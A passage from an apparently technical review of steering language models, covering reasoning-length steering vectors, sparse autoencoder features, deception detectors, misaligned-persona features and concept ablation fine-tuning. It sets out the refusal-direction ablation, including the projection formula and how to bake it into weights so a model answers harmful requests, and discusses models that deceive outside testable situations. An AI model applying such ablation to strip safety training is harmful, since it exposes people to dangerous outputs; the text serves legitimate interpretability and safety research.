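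The researchers made contrastive pairs from the model's own answers, so nobody had to write any. They collected a fast and a slow answer to each of several thousand mathematics problems and kept the pairs in which both were correct. They cut each fast answer after its second step and each slow one at about the same length, then recorded the activations at the end of each shortened answer. Matching the lengths stops the vector from merely encoding the position in the text. Pairs for a trained switch need the same kind of precaution.

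They took the slow-to-fast difference for half of the pairs and the fast-to-slow difference for the other half, then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. Because half of the differences point one way and half the other, that direction is the line between slow and fast. They added it in the later layers at every token, with positive α for faster thinking. These are the results on AIME 2024 for two models.

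| α | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: accuracy, tokens | Qwen3-8B: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 73.8%, 14,255 | 75.4%, 15,910 |
| 0 | 69.2%, 10,680 | 75.0%, 14,754 |
| 4 | 60.8%, 8,000 | 73.8%, 14,131 |
| 8 | 56.7%, 5,950 | 73.3%, 13,432 |
| 12 | 38.3%, 3,894 | 74.2%, 13,236 |
| 16 | 21.7%, 1,784 | 73.3%, 12,840 |

Reasoning length changes steadily with α in both models, whereas an on-off switch does not allow gradual control. The same range of α cut the length by 83% in one model and by only 13% in the other, so each model needs its own calibration. Averaged over models and tests, shortening the reasoning this way gave accuracy 8 to 11 points higher than stopping it early at the same length and requiring an answer.

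The steering vector was derived from mathematics data, and its side effects were larger outside mathematics. At α = 16, Qwen3-8B used about a fifth fewer tokens on both MATH500 and a programming test, but its accuracy fell by one point on MATH500 and by nine points, from 66.5% to 57.5%, on the programming test.

Qwen3-8B also has a trained reasoning toggle. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, turning it off lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 far more than any steering strength did for this model. But the toggle also shortened answers by 64%, compared with 13% at Lin and colleagues' strongest steering setting, so these results don't show that steering preserves accuracy better for the same reduction in length. The two studies also measured different accuracies for the unmodified model with thinking on, 63% in one and 75% in the other, presumably because they used different prompts, sampling or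 length limits.

Lin and colleagues did not use the toggle as a baseline, and they steered only while thinking was on. A fair test would compare accuracy under the toggle and the vector at equal length, using the same problems and settings. It could also apply the vector with thinking off, to see whether steering removes the reasoning that leaks into the visible answer.

Steering can change in the middle of an answer, unlike a label placed at the start of a prompt. An operator could also vary an adapter's strength or a concept flag from token to token. Lin and colleagues estimated difficulty at each token from how much the model's early layers disagree with its final prediction. They steered the model to slow down when difficulty jumped above its recent level and let it speed up afterwards. Averaged over four models and four tests, accuracy rose by 1.3 points and length fell by 8.6%. The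 gains on single tests are small. Qwen3-8B improved by 2.5 points on AIME 2024, or six of the 240 sampled answers.

### Features found without pairs

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for directions without being told what to look for. In its basic form, an SAE turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths f and then reconstructs h from them:

f = ReLU(W_e·h + b), ĥ = W_d·f + b′

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

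ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalizes every active feature, so the network learns to represent each activation with a few of its many thousands of features. Researchers or a language model then examine the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label it. To steer, researchers add the feature's column of W_d to the residual stream, just as CAA adds v.

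A feature can also turn out to govern a behaviour that ordinary training produced. The best-known example is refusal, though the researchers who found it used labelled prompts rather than an SAE. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the resulting direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones. With r as the direction scaled to length 1, the removal is

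h′ = h − (h·r)r

If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The same operation can be built permanently into the weights by replacing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W′ = W − r·rᵀ·W.

Steering can sometimes override safety training. It failed to produce coherent toxic summaries, but removing one direction made a model answer harmful requests fluently. A trained safety mode therefore gives little protection to a model whose weights are public, because anyone with a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts can look for the direction, whether or not the developer has built in a switch.

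### Behaviours for which nobody has pairs

The strongest argument for discovered features is that they might work for behaviours that nobody can demonstrate. To train a switch for deception, a developer needs deceptive answers. If a model deceives only in situations that its testers cannot recreate, they cannot collect examples of it deceiving without being told to. They can tell it to lie and use those answers, but lying on instruction may differ internally from lying without it.

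Bajwa and Poesio's results suggest that pairs showing one kind of deception do not capture every other kind. They trained detectors on a model that a system prompt had described as honest or deceptive. Their best detector had an AUROC of 0.992 on another test where the context defined the deception, but the best score was only 0.706 on role-played scenarios where the lie was in the answer itself.

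Training an SAE doesn't require examples chosen to show deception. If the model represents deception, one of the SAE's features might respond to it, and an investigator could notice that feature without looking for it. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) comes closest to this. It compared the activity of GPT-4o's SAE features before and after fine-tuning on narrow bad behaviour, such as insecure code, and found that several of the features that had become more active represented misaligned personas. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly, and its activity helped to predict whether a fine-tuned model would be misaligned.

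The investigators found this feature without writing pairs of toxic and ordinary personas, and the training data contained only code or advice. A developer using contrastive pairs would probably have compared secure with insecure code and missed the broader character behind the behaviour. But the investigators found the cause of a misalignment they already knew about, using prompts that showed it and an earlier version of the model for comparison. Finding a behaviour that has never appeared in any test would be much harder, and this work does not show that it is possible.

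The main objection to relying on SAEs comes from AxBench, where their features steered worse than a simple average of labelled examples. But AxBench also notes that automatic labels tend to describe individual words rather than broader ideas, so part of the failure may lie in the labels. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to something in the input from features that have a clear effect on the output, and finds that the same feature rarely does both. Dropping features with little effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold, which made SAEs competitive with supervised methods.

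That reply does not cover features that are missing altogether. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, trained with different random seeds, shared only about 30% of their features. A developer who finds no feature for deception therefore cannot conclude that the model does not represent deception.

A discovered feature may also be useful even if it steers badly. Once investigators know that a toxic persona exists, they can collect texts that activate it, write ordinary counterparts, and train a switch or a vector on the pairs. Using the SAE to find the distinction and contrastive training to control the behaviour seems better than using either method for both, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

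### Removing a direction during training

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, which uses discovered directions only during training (*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, 2025). Before training, they use an SAE or principal component analysis to look for directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts, and interpret them by reading the texts that activate them. They then remove these directions from the activations at every step of fine-tuning, using the same formula that removes refusal. Afterwards, they run the model normally.

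Concept ablation makes the model fit the training data without using the unwanted concept, so training should do little to strengthen it. In tests on emergent misalignment, the method cut misaligned answers by a factor of ten without changing the training data or reducing performance on the trained task. Inoculation prompting has the same goal, but it supplies the unwanted trait in the prompt so that training doesn't have to build it into the weights. Concept ablation needs no such prompt, so it leaves no obvious phrase for a later user to imitate, but someone has to identify the right directions in advance.

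The same step might also keep a trained switch from controlling the wrong property. If candid answers in the training pairs are usually longer, a developer could remove a direction for length during training, so that the model has to link s to candour instead. But Casademunt and colleagues did not apply their method to a labelled switch, and a property such as length may be spread over more directions than a developer can find.

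### The methods side by side

The most informative experiment would train a labelled switch and a steering vector on the same pairs, then compare both with a plain prompt at equal text quality. Panickssery and colleagues came close to this, but their fine-tuned copies had no label. The table below therefore combines results from different models and tasks. Asterisks mark entries inferred without direct experimental support.

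| | Trained switch | Steering vector from pairs | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Labelled answers, from 900 to more than 500,000 examples | From about 100 to a few thousand pairs | No labels to train the SAE, but many activations, and labels for the features afterwards |
| Training cost | A fine-tuning run | Minutes for an averaged vector, more for a trained one | High once per model, then almost nothing per feature* |
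| Running cost | A few extra tokens, or an adapter* | One addition per steered layer and token* | The same as for a vector* |
| Degrees of control | The trained settings, and a continuous scale for adapters | Continuous over a limited range that differs between models | Continuous, but weak unless the feature affects the output |
| Unknown behaviours | No, because training needs examples* | No, because the average needs examples* | Possible if the feature exists and someone recognises it* |
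| Side effects | Leakage between modes and, in some designs, lost ability | Invented facts, repetition and lost coherence at high strength | Poorer instruction following as strength rises |
| Ease of removal | Hard when modes share weights*, easy for a separate adapter | Immediate, by setting α to zero | Immediate for steering, though the feature stays in the model |
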